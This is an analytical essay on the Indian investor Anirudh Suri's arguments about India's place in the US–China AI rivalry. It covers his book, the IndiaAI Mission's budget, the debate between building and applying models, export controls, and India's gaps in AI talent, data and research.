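# Anirudh Suri on India's place in the great-power contest over AI

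## Who Anirudh Suri is and the Indian debate he addresses

Anirudh Suri is an Indian venture investor who writes about technology and the rivalry between states. In his book *The Great Tech Game* (2022), he argues that technology now decides the rank of nations. In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle: Talent, Data, and R&D*, Suri (2025) asked whether India could compete and lead in artificial intelligence (AI) or would keep a minor role. He thinks it will stay a minor power unless it builds up research talent, data and R&D as well as computing capacity.

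Anirudh Suri is managing partner of India Internet Fund, a technology-focused venture capital fund with bases in India and the United States, and a nonresident scholar in the Technology and Society Program at Carnegie India, a New Delhi think tank. Carnegie India's profile of him, *Anirudh Suri*, lists both posts, as does the biography on his podcast episode of 21 May 2026, and no change has come to light since. He previously worked for the Indian government in New Delhi, the consultancy McKinsey in New York, the investment bank Goldman Sachs in London and the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank in Beijing. He also studied Mandarin at the Beijing Foreign Studies University.

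This background suits his questions about states, institutions and money, and he has worked in both the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. He is not an AI researcher. His degrees are in economics and political science, business and public administration, so he relies on other people's work for technical matters. As a technology investor, he also has a financial interest in policies that favour the sector. The views in the paper on India's missing pieces are his alone. Carnegie India, founded in 2016, is part of the network of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which takes no institutional positions on public policy.

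### The podcasts

Suri also runs *The Great Tech Game Podcast*, which shares its name with the book. He interviews founders, officials, investors and academics about technology and geopolitics, and had reached episode 54 by late May 2026. Episodes 47 to 53 also belong to a second series, *AI Futures*, which he made for the India AI Impact Summit. The Indian government held this international conference in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, a year after a similar summit in Paris.

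In *AI Futures*, Suri describes the series as produced "in collaboration with" the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and as the "intellectual prelude" to the summit. In the launch notice of 22 January 2026, *Introducing AI FUTURES*, Suri (2026) called it the summit's official podcast. Both descriptions are Suri's, not the ministry's. The ministry was the natural partner because it had a leading role in organising the summit, according to CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). Suri therefore worked on the series with the same government whose AI effort he considers incomplete in his paper. This doesn't mean that officials chose his questions, but he takes part in Indian AI policy as well as commenting on it.

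Despite the word "prelude", many of the episodes came out after the summit had closed, and he recorded some of the conversations there. They range widely:

- On 5 May 2026 he spoke with Ganesh Ramakrishnan, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay who leads BharatGen, a government-backed project to build multilingual AI models. They discussed what India would need for a "DeepSeek moment" of its own, after the Chinese company whose models had shown how far a latecomer could get.
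- On 28 April the guest was Didier Nkurikiyimfura of Smart Africa, an organisation working towards a single digital market across more than 50 African countries. One topic was what India and Africa might do together on computing capacity and training.
- On 25 March he asked the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, who had led the negotiations for the first binding international treaty on AI, whether a global treaty was possible.

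The guests speak for themselves, and some of their opinions are in tension with Suri's. In the episode of 21 May, the investor Kanwal Rekhi challenged the conventional view of "brain drain", and the discussion covered the idea that emigration to the United States had given India a "brain trust" there. In his paper, Suri counts talent among the things India lacks.

### The Mission, the stack and the models

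The government's main instrument is the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme approved in March 2024 with a budget of Rs. 10,371.92 crore (nearly 104 billion rupees, or about $1.3 billion by Suri's conversion). Among other things, the Mission supports Indian companies that develop AI models and helps them obtain GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run them. People in the field call the processing capacity of these chips "compute".

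Compute is one layer of what Suri and others call the AI stack, meaning everything an AI industry needs. His paper lists seven layers: computing, data, talent, research and development, capital, algorithms and applications. Data are the text, speech, images and records from which a model learns. Talent is the people who do research and development in universities and company laboratories, and capital is the money that pays for that work. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and produces answers, and applications are the products that people such as farmers, clerks and patients use. Separating the layers is useful because having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. For example, a country can buy thousands of GPUs and still lack the researchers to use them well.

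Most of the Indian argument is about one product of the stack, the foundation model. This is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The most common type is the large language model, which is used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training is the expensive stage, in which many GPUs process an enormous collection of material and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model handles that material well. A bank or a hospital can then adapt the finished model to its own purposes for far less than the original training cost.

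A sovereign model is a foundation model that a country builds and controls at home to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Sovereignty comes in degrees, since a model that Indian engineers train on imported chips still relies on foreign hardware. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) drew on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that this does not force them to depend on the United States or China.

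Nearly everyone in this debate cites the same Indian technological success, digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared digital systems on which public bodies and private companies can build their own services. DPI includes Aadhaar, the national identity system, but the usual example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which carries instant payments. Banks and payment apps all connect to UPI, so customers of different providers can pay each other, and a new company can offer payments without first building a network.

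### Building models or applying them

Because training a foundation model costs much more than adapting one, India can choose between paying for its own models and concentrating on using those that American and Chinese companies have already trained. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) named Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software services company Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, as a spokesman for using existing models, and Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, as a spokesman for building new ones.

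Nilekani's argument is economic. In a speech on 6 August 2026, which IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) reported, he said that Western companies were concentrating on larger models, more chips and more data centres. He argued that such infrastructure "eventually gets commoditised", meaning that suppliers become interchangeable, prices fall and the value moves to applications. He said India could then become the "AI use-case capital of the world", using its experience of DPI as the foundation for services in agriculture, health care and education. In an interview the same week, he told Mukherjee (2026), in *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI*, that India would apply AI at population scale as it had done with DPI. IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) reported that in October he still predicted that India would lead in how AI reaches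 large numbers of people.

India's present position gives this view some support. Analysts interviewed by the Singapore broadcaster CNA for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought that India was not yet pushing the AI frontier and that wider adoption was its more immediate concern. The comparison with DPI is weaker. With UPI and Aadhaar, India built the shared bottom layer itself and let private companies build on top. If it applied foreign models, India would own the top layer and rent the bottom one, which is nearly the reverse. It is also unclear how far the DPI precedent applies to AI. Kapur and Narayanan (2026), in *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, advised governments, including India's, to learn from DPI without using it as a comprehensive blueprint for public investment in AI.

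Raghavan's answer is about dependence. He told the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026 that Indians were wrong to take pride in being the largest users of ChatGPT. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports his argument that Indian users' queries leave the country and foreign companies train their models on them. As the models get better, Indians use them more, and the cycle repeats. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this with the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth.

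The loop depends on the supplier's contract, since a supplier can agree not to train on a customer's queries. The more serious worry is that no supplier can promise how its own government will act. This happened in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to advanced AI, and Business Today judged that the step lent weight to Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation". The following month, Suri's own institute published an argument along the same lines. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) drew a lesson from semiconductors and urged India to ask what the world needs rather than which applications it could build on someone else's infrastructure.

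Nilekani expects models to become very cheap, while Raghavan worries that a foreign government could restrict their export, and they could both be right. Both want AI that works by voice and in Indian languages, which Raghavan supports by saying that almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. They disagree about whether the underlying model has to be Indian. Each man's opinion also fits his business interests, since Raghavan's company develops models and Nilekani is non-executive chairman of a company that sells software services.

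Money and engineering have gone into building Indian models during 2026. Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters early in the year and plans one with a trillion, for work such as coding and cybersecurity that Raghavan considers beyond small models. In June it raised $300 million in a round led by the Indian technology company HCLTech. Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) reported that he then called for investment in domestic models, compute and talent together. In *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Lan (2026) cited Indian reports of a first series of foundation models under the Mission, named Chariot-1.

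Yet on the day of Raghavan's speech, Sarvam itself opened its "Token Factory", a service that gives developers access to both its own models and foreign ones through a single interface. Sarvam presents the service as an Indian alternative for running models, on GPUs inside the country. Some of the foreign models are Chinese and open-weight, meaning anyone may download their parameters. Critics asked whether a company with preferential access to GPUs from the government should build a business on other people's models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, thought the question legitimate but secondary. In their view, the government has backed selected champions without creating the wider industry that would make such companies viable, and success should be measured by the depth of that industry rather than the number of firms chosen or GPUs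 handed out.

Nilekani focuses on the top layer of the stack and Raghavan on the model. Suri's 2025 paper focuses on what a model depends on, especially the researchers, data and research institutions that money for chips alone does not provide. If he is right, deciding to build a model will achieve little until those are in place.

In his book, Suri looks to history for the link between technology and the power of states. His 2025 paper uses national statistics to compare India with its competitors layer by layer. His columns and interviews draw on current events, and some date from well before the Delhi summit. The Carnegie Endowment lists a November 2023 piece for the business site MoneyControl about Sam Altman's removal as head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and what it might mean for AI.

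## Evidence from history: "The Great Tech Game" and the US–China rivalry

Suri bases his case that technology decides the rank of nations on a comparison across several thousand years. His book divides history into four "great games", contests in which states win or lose wealth and power. The Carnegie Endowment summarised them after a panel on the book in April 2022. In the agricultural game, societies competed to produce a surplus, which made more complex societies possible. In the trading game, the winners controlled choke points, the narrow places through which commerce had to pass. The industrial and colonial game brought the western European powers to the top. In the present game, technology increasingly shapes economic and political relations between states.

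Suri holds that each game has influenced the one after it. In *Destiny in a microchip*, an essay written for the Deccan Herald soon after the book came out, he finds traces of all four within an hour of central Delhi: the farmland of the great river plains, a pottery town that once supplied the Silk Roads, the factories of Ghaziabad and Noida, and the digital companies of Gurgaon. The older economies survive, but the advantage has moved to whoever leads in the newest one. He also thinks technology now changes every other sector, so a country that falls behind in it would lose ground in farming and manufacturing too.

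Suri infers from this that latecomers lose rank. According to Yash Gupte's review for the Pune International Centre, *The Great Tech Game* warns that countries that neglect technology now will become dependent on others, just as those that missed the industrial revolution fell behind. Gupte also reports a narrower example, Britain's dominance of undersea telegraph cables, which gave it leverage over other states. Suri looks for today's equivalent in fields such as AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology.

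Suri says a country needs talent, capital, technology, strategy and policy to win the present game. In StratNews Global's *India Must Be Early In Tech Innovation Waves Like BioTech, ClimateTech*, an interview about the book, he said that India had plenty of talent and capital but lacked the other three. He added, though, that the combined bank balances of India's hundred or so "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, would not match that of one big technology firm. He has also since changed his assessment of talent, which his 2025 paper treats as one of India's missing pieces. The list is a reasonable set of headings for a government to work through, but it is a loose theory of why countries win, because Suri does not say how much of each component is enough, and "technology" is both the prize and one of the conditions for winning it.

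### Digital colonialism and the "tech nation"

A country that loses the game risks what Suri calls digital colonialism, in which foreign technology companies dominate its digital economy and take most of the value, much as European trading companies turned monopolies into political control and sent the wealth home. One part of this is data colonialism. In the Deccan Herald essay, Suri compares the collection of data with the seizure of land under *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that land belonged to nobody and was free to claim. He points out that India, now proud of its huge number of smartphone users, was once the "jewel in the crown" of the British empire.

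The comparison with land is weak in one respect, because copying data doesn't deprive its owner of it as seizing a field does. India stands to lose the profit from the data and control over the systems that process it. Suri gets closer to this when he asks who owns the infrastructure, who can cut off a region's access, and who gains most from the new industries. The US restricted access to advanced AI models in June 2026, which showed that his question about access was practical.

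Suri doesn't think digital colonialism is inevitable. He argues that states today have more power to resist than colonised societies had, and that India's identity system and open digital platforms could offer a fairer way of owning and using data. He also hopes that competition among the big companies will push some of them to treat customers better, that social movements will take up the cause, and that blockchain and other decentralised systems will provide alternatives. India can use its power as a state and develop its digital platforms, but its government doesn't control the companies, campaigners and engineers on whom the other three depend. Suri presents those three as possibilities in the essay, without evidence that they will help.

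Suri's main remedy is for India to become "a tech nation, not just a talent nation". The 5 Dariya News article *India must become a tech nation, not just a talent nation* (2022) quotes the passage at length. India's software industry has relied on labour arbitrage, selling the work of engineers who cost less than their foreign counterparts. Suri wants it to move to technology arbitrage, in which Indian companies own technology that others must pay to use. That would require well-funded basic research and a place in the "Circle of Five" (apparently the five leading countries) in several strategic sectors. He expects this to take years and perhaps a couple of decades.

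The same passage covers adoption, though commentators on Suri tend to stress ownership. He wants technology and data to raise productivity in every sector, and he names agriculture, education and health care as sectors in which India could find a global niche. His history therefore leads him to want India both to build AI models and to apply them.

### India as a swing state

Suri calls the relationship between the United States and China a "tech cold war", although he leaves open whether the comparison with the first Cold War is a good one. China has long kept American technology companies out of its market, and the United States has more recently restricted Chinese ones. The two therefore compete for "digital swing states", countries whose choice of technology could tip the balance. In *How Ladakh and Doklam played into US' great tech game*, an excerpt from *The Great Tech Game*, he names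 Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, India and Singapore as swing states, using a list from the American think tank New America.

Suri considers India the most important of them and compares it with China in the 1970s, when President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger drew China towards the United States. China was then poorer than its neighbour the Soviet Union, America's main opponent, and had recently fought it. India is likewise poorer than its neighbour China and disputes its border with it. In each case, Suri argues, the United States gained a partner that could open a second front against its rival.

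India's move towards the United States was not obvious in advance. Around 2014 and 2015, Chinese companies became some of the largest investors in Indian start-ups, and Indian founders began visiting China instead of Silicon Valley because the Chinese market looked more like their own. India and China then confronted each other at the border, at Doklam in 2017 and in Ladakh in 2020. Suri concedes that these confrontations may have been either a cause or a result of India's move towards the United States. "Regardless", he writes, India has now moved "quite deep into the US camp". The excerpt's title suggests a causal story that Suri leaves unsettled.

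Suri also expects alliances to change. States used to choose allies for their military strength, trade, location or culture. Now they also want allies with large digital markets, advanced technology and materials critical to supply chains. He sees early signs of this in the Quad, which joins India with the United States, Japan and Australia, and in AUKUS, a pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Partners in such groups can contribute intelligence agencies, technology firms and even hackers without raising their defence budgets. He predicts that countries with unusual cyber capabilities will be in demand, and he wants India to build both defensive and offensive ones.

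Suri discussed the subject again in a later interview, probably from April 2025, which Sengupta described in *The US-China Tech War And India's Strategic Options*. By then the United States had widened its restrictions on chips and investment, and China had tightened its control over rare earths, 17 metals needed for products such as high-performance magnets. Suri warned that India could face higher prices and shortages, but he also saw opportunities for it in chip design and rare-earth processing. He was more hopeful than the sceptics about iCET, a US–Indian initiative on critical technologies. He said it had made "substantial progress" under President Biden, including in defence engines, and that shared interests would sustain it under a less friendly administration.

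Suri treats India's alignment with the United States as a fact and wants India to benefit from it, but he does not recommend joining the American bloc fully. In the excerpt he warns India to think hard about its strategic autonomy, meaning its freedom to decide for itself, and he cites the former national security adviser Shivshankar Menon in favour of working closely with all the major powers. Singh (2025), in a review titled *The Great Tech Game*, goes further and credits him with a call for "Digital Non-Alignment" among developing countries. That label does not fit well with a country so closely aligned with the United States. Suri is better described as wanting India to cooperate with the United States while building technology of its own that gives it leverage over everyone. He says little about what India should give up if Washington makes access to chips conditional on loyalty.

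Suri expects the rivalry to raise India's value, but *Heads you win, tails I lose*, an unsigned essay in India's World, argues that India loses either way. Suri contributes to the magazine, but nothing in the essay identifies it as his, and its argument closely resembles one that Sharma and Prasad made in *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, so it is safer to treat it as another author's position. The essay argues that when the two powers compete, they restrict the flow of technology and materials to everyone, and when they make peace, Washington has less reason to court China's neighbours. Full alignment with one side would remove the restrictions, but the author considers it against India's long-term interests and recommends open technologies, international collaboration and wide adoption instead.

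### How far the history carries the argument

A historical analogy can show that something is possible and suggest how it happens. The telegraph cables, for example, show how control of a network that others need can turn into political power. But Suri's analogies cannot show how often this happens, because he chose the cases and has no comparison group of countries that adopted a technology early and still failed to rise. Many countries would fit, including the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite, and France, which gave millions of households an online service, Minitel, in the 1980s, well before most people had heard of the internet.

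Some latecomers have also done very well. The United States industrialised after Britain and overtook it. China was poor in the 1970s, as Suri assumes when he compares it with India, and is now one of the two leading technological powers. India's record also fits the scheme poorly, because its early success did not last. Suri credits the early Indian civilisations with success in the agricultural game and India with a valuable place in the trading game, yet India became a victim of the industrial and colonial game. He claims only that earlier games influence later ones, which is compatible with a country keeping its lead, losing it or coming from behind.

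The word "technology" also makes it hard to say what separates the fourth game from the other three, because irrigation, ocean-going ships and steam engines were all technologies. Readers also differ on the number of games. A short notice in The Tribune, *'The Great Tech Game' for supremacy*, combines agriculture and trade into a single game that began around 10,000 BC.

The essay in India's World draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who reads the same history differently. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the winners of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, meaning technologies that, like AI, have uses across the whole economy. On Ding's account, Britain rose between 1780 and 1840 because mechanical skills spread through its industries, and the United States rose after 1870 by spreading methods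 such as manufacture with interchangeable parts. If Ding is right, India could rise in rank by applying AI well even if others invent it, and Suri's "Circle of Five" matters less. The two accounts overlap, since Suri also wants technology in every sector. Choosing between them would require a systematic comparison of countries, which a sequence of great games does not provide.

Reviewers have mostly not challenged the book's historical method. Gupte's review is favourable throughout. Singh praises the book's breadth but thinks technically trained readers will want more detail on how blockchain and generative AI work. He adds that critics might call Suri too optimistic about state-led strategy, given the complications of democratic policymaking and resistance from established businesses, but he treats this objection as a sign of how urgent the book's message is.

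The Carnegie panel, organised by Suri's own institute, engaged more closely with India's position. Mohan Kumar, Jahnavi Phalkey and Rajan Anandan discussed the book with him. The participants saw Indian strengths in finance, agriculture and health technology, but weak digital infrastructure in rural areas and too little attention to research. They also doubted his idea of exporting India's digital systems as a model. They argued that technology carries the values of the people who make it, so societies need to shape technology as well as adapt to it. This matters for Suri's theory because a country could climb in his ranking and still dislike the result.

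### The rivalry in 2025 and 2026

Events since the book came out have tested its account of India as a prize. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that put China in the most restricted of three tiers and India in the middle one. Sharma and Prasad noted in India's World that India therefore faced quotas, licences and requests for authorisation, despite its growing partnership with the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

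China's rare-earth controls are the best support for Suri's history because they work like a choke point in his trading game. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven of the metals, and in October it announced wider controls that also covered foreign products containing Chinese material. The controls hurt India as well as their intended target. Sharma and Kotasthane (2026), in *India has Leverage Against the US and China*, report that the shortage halved Bajaj Auto's production of Chetak electric scooters in July 2025 compared with a year earlier.

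China's rare-earth controls also helped to bring about a partial truce. Washington banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then reversed the ban. The scholars Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, cited in the India's World essay, think the controls prompted the reversal. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a wider deal in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a broader trade deal (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). The licences for the original seven metals remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). By late November Trump and Xi had met three times that year, according to The News International's *China makes fresh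 move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

Yet the United States tightened its chip controls in the same month. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting capacity in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply such chips, anywhere in the world, to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, said the rule aimed to stop buyers using remote access to get round the existing restrictions. An Indian data centre that wanted large Chinese customers would come under the rule.

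The rule also requires licences, except for American-owned companies, for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries where Washington fears diversion to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. India is not among them. Three of the five are on the list of swing states that Suri cites. He describes the great powers as wooing such countries, but here the United States has treated them as possible routes for chips to reach China.

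These developments support Suri's view that technology is central to the rivalry, but they also suggest that the US and China are not two sealed camps. The two governments can trade concessions on minerals while one of them closes a loophole on chips. In *Chips, Code, and Control*, Abhivardhan and Panda (2026) reach a similar conclusion about semiconductors. They see no single technological cold war and consider the demand that other countries choose sides increasingly outdated.

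India has moved closer to an American-led group. The United States left India out when it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, in December 2025. In NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, the former diplomat Syed Akbaruddin argued that India would be a partner rather than a customer only if it controlled choke points of its own. India joined two months later, at the Delhi summit. On 15 November 2026 it signed the group's San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries, the Deccan Chronicle reported in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

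The declaration commits its signatories to little. Makhana Mornings's *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the text neither names China nor guarantees access to controlled technology. Singapore, for example, signed on the day that BIS released the rule adding Singapore to the licensing list.

Membership has not protected India from American pressure either. In July 2026 the United States put a 10 per cent tariff on Indian goods, and the Senate later passed a bill that would allow tariffs of up to 100 per cent over India's purchases of Russian oil. Suri's forecast that technological cooperation would outlast a change of administration has held up so far, but his view of India as indispensable to Washington looks doubtful. Pai (2025) had already rejected that view in *India Isn't a Global Swing Power but Should Aim to Become One*. He takes a swing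 power to be a country whose support both rivals need, and he pointed out that India could not stop China from helping Pakistan during a military conflict or dissuade the United States from singling it out for tariffs.

Sharma and Kotasthane reply that India has leverage now if it acts where the other side would suffer more and face political consequences. Against the United States, they suggest buying fewer American weapons, taxing Californian almonds, reviewing American companies' mergers and delaying a trade deal. Almost all of these measures rely on India's power as a customer. India also hosts more than 2,100 centres where foreign companies, including some of the largest American ones, do research and development, but Sharma and Kotasthane advise against extreme measures there because India itself would be badly exposed. The centres employ Indian engineers to develop technology that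 foreign companies own, and Suri wants India to move beyond this role as a "talent nation".

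## Evidence from national comparisons: India's gaps in talent, data and research

Those engineers are one reason Indian officials count talent among the country's strengths in AI. In his February 2025 Carnegie paper, Suri uses national statistics to argue that India has many people who can build with AI but few who can advance it. He finds similar gaps in data and research.

The IndiaAI Mission has plans for all seven layers of the AI stack, but Suri argues that in practice the government had worked only on access to chips and, to some extent, models for Indian languages. He accepts the decision to begin with chips, because so much of the world's advanced chip capacity is in Taiwan, which China might invade. He objects that the government did not follow this with money and attention for talent, data and research.

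Suri wants India to change its strategy as well as its budget. The government think tank NITI Aayog calls India's approach "AI for All", meaning that AI should benefit the whole of society. Suri would keep this approach and add a "Competitiveness in AI" strategy to make India a place where people invent new AI. The two strategies can require different spending. For example, a crop-advice service in Marathi can run on a model built by someone else, while a research laboratory may produce nothing useful to farmers for ten years.

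### Talent

Suri sorts AI workers into three tiers, using a scheme from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. People in the top tier do cutting-edge research, those in the middle tier develop applications, and those in the lowest tier fit finished tools into a company's daily work. Suri puts "implementers" in the lowest tier, while the commission puts them in the middle one, but his argument depends on the line between the top and middle tiers.

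India has a strong pool of talent below the top tier. Its developers are the second-largest national community on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Suri cites a forecast that they will outnumber American developers by 2028. Top researchers, however, tend to leave. They typically take a first degree in India, perhaps at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), then go to the United States or Europe for graduate study and stay there to work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blamed weaknesses in Indian higher education for sending so many students abroad for their PhDs.

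The think tank MacroPolo tracks where leading AI researchers study and work. According to its figures, nearly all Indian AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but by 2022 almost 20 per cent had stayed. Suri takes this as proof that India can keep them. The change is encouraging, but two data points three years apart are weak evidence of a trend, and the pandemic disrupted study abroad between them.

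Suri criticises the government for recommending more AI courses without asking why the best researchers leave. He thinks they go where they find other good researchers, employers and funders, so India has to create such places. He proposes that 25 to 30 universities train top-tier researchers and that public and private money support four to six research centres with globally competitive salaries. The centres would also recruit Indians working abroad. His model is the laboratory that Facebook opened in Paris, which he credits with keeping researchers in France.

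Suri has two further proposals for enlarging the workforce. One is a visa for scientists from Africa, the Middle East and other parts of Asia, so that India would gain from the brain drain in those regions, though this would be awkward for a government that hopes to speak for the Global South. The other is to persuade 25 to 30 technology companies to follow Microsoft, which has promised to train 10 million people in AI skills over five years. Matching that number would mean training at least 250 million people, so the proposal is better read as an aspiration than a plan.

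More recent estimates also show a shortage of leading researchers. Outlook Business' *India Needs 10,000–15,000 Top Tier AI Researchers to Win the Race* reported figures that the investor Rajan Anandan gave at the Delhi summit. He put the number of leading AI researchers at barely 200 in India, about 3,000 in the United States and 2,300 in Britain. The counts are rough, and his target for India is several times his figure for the United States, but India would still be far behind even if the counts were off by a large margin.

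Abhishek Singh, then head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, instead treated talent as a strength in October 2025, according to The Secretariat's *Fuel For Digital Future* (2025). He pointed out that every big technology company employs people of Indian origin. Many of those people work abroad, and Suri counts those who do as lost.

### Data

Indians produce an enormous amount of data, but Indian model developers can't easily get it. Foreign platforms such as Google and Meta hold most of it and have little reason to share it. Indian telecoms, shopping and payment companies hold more, but each keeps its data separate. Ministries have records ranging from port traffic to toll booths, often in a form that no model can use. Text in most Indian languages is also scarce. Even the well-funded Sarvam had to train on synthetic data generated by other models.

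Suri thinks data will probably be India's hardest problem. Foreign companies can copy whatever is on the public internet, including text in Indian languages, so only data they can't reach would give Indian developers an advantage.

The Mission responded with a single government platform for datasets, modelled on the American company Hugging Face. Suri doubts that one platform can meet AI developers' needs, and he expects a government-run one to have gaps, poor labelling and bad data. The government's older open-data portal already had out-of-date files in inconsistent formats.

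He would therefore encourage several data marketplaces, including private ones like those Amazon and Snowflake run in the United States. Ministries would open their datasets, and a national chief data officer would find the useful ones and enforce quality standards. He suggests digitising and transcribing old regional radio, television and newspapers to get more material in Indian languages, which he thinks would scale better than asking volunteers for samples. Data exchanges, built on the same principles as India's digital public infrastructure, would let new companies use data that a few large firms now monopolise.

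After corresponding with the China specialist Matt Sheehan, Suri writes in a note to the paper that China gained much of its supposed advantage in data passively, because it had big technology companies. This complicates the case for a national data strategy in India, which has fewer such companies and can't create them by appointing a chief data officer.

Privacy is the obvious objection, and critics have already attacked earlier attempts to sell government datasets. Suri replies that the marketplaces would carry only data that doesn't identify anyone, that the exchanges would rest on consent, and that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 sets legal limits. This is a good answer for port and toll records, but a much weaker one for the speech and messages that pass through telecoms networks, which he also suggests using. People can often be recognised from what they say even without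 their names, and he leaves the "necessary regulatory guardrails" undefined.

Consent is also harder to apply to AI than to payments. A UPI user approves one transfer at a time, but someone who lets a developer train a model on their messages can't easily withdraw them after the model has been trained. The Mission has selected a project at IIT Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of some training data from a model. Yet the Mission's whole budget for safe and trusted AI is only about Rs. 20 crore (200 million rupees), according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply to Parliament, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

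His doubts about the platform, now called AIKosh, have largely proved correct. By July 2025 it had over 3,000 datasets but only 6,000 registered users and 13,000 downloads, according to PIB, the government's press office. The Secretariat reported in October that only a few ministries had uploaded the time-series or geospatial data that developers need, and that companies remained wary of sharing theirs. Singh himself said that data was "the key thing that remains".

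### Research

India spends about 0.6 per cent of its GDP on research and development, while innovation-focused countries typically spend 3 to 4 per cent. Companies pay for about 36 per cent of the Indian total, compared with roughly 70 per cent in the United States. Suri has no exact figure for AI research, but he considers both public and private spending on it negligible.

Suri takes his rankings from *Mapping India's AI Potential* (Chahal, Abdulla and colleagues, 2021). India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications between 2010 and 2019 but fifteenth for citations, and it ranked eighth for AI patents between 2002 and 2019. Only 16 per cent of its AI papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten largest producers. He concludes that India produces plenty of research but that its quality lags.

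The citation figures support this better than the patents do. Patent counts depend on legal costs and on how well courts protect patents, as he concedes. A laboratory can also have great influence while publishing its methods and giving away its models, as DeepSeek did. The figures were already old when he used them, since they stop three years before ChatGPT appeared, but newer data show much the same pattern. D'Monte (2025), in *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study*, reported that India produced 9.2 per cent of the world's AI research in 2023, against China's 23.2 per cent, and still trailed in citations, patents and well-known models.

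The government prefers a different Stanford ranking, which puts India third in the world for AI "vibrancy". That index also includes factors such as start-ups, infrastructure and government policy, so India can rank third on it and fifteenth on another list without either being wrong.

Suri also uses the Mission's budget to show how little India spends on research. He calculates that the Rs. 10,372 crore budget allots about Rs. 4,500 crore (43 per cent) to infrastructure, Rs. 2,000 crore (19 per cent) to start-ups and Rs. 990 crore (under 10 per cent) to three AI research centres. Over five years, the Rs. 990 crore gives each centre about $7 million a year for salaries, computing and data.

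The amount is small, but it isn't part of the Mission's budget. The centres are a separate scheme, as the Ministry of Education's *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan announces 3 Centres of Excellence in AI* (2024) shows, and the Ministry of Education (2023) had told Parliament about them more than seven months before the Cabinet approved the Mission. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gives this division:

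| Part of the Mission | Rs. crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (Indian foundation models) | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 200 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The Mission does pay for some research, since the Innovation Centre develops models and the skills programme includes PhD fellowships. The official figures support Suri's argument most strongly on data, which gets less than 2 per cent of the money.

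The government has also spent much less than it planned. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the Mission spent Rs. 19 crore in 2024–25, and that the government cut the next year's budget from Rs. 2,000 crore to Rs. 800 crore and set aside Rs. 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spends both years' budgets in full, it will have used less than 18 per cent of its total by the end of its third year, and how to divide the money matters less while most of it is unspent.

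Research funding has grown outside the Mission. A new fund for research, development and innovation is to provide Rs. 1 lakh crore (a trillion rupees) over six years. It offers low-interest loans and equity to companies with technologies already at an advanced stage, so it meets Suri's demand for more private research but does little for basic science. The National Research Foundation, which makes grants, is closer to what universities need. Its planned budget is half as large, at Rs. 50,000 crore over five years, and the government is contributing only Rs. 14,000 crore of that. Both cover many fields besides AI.

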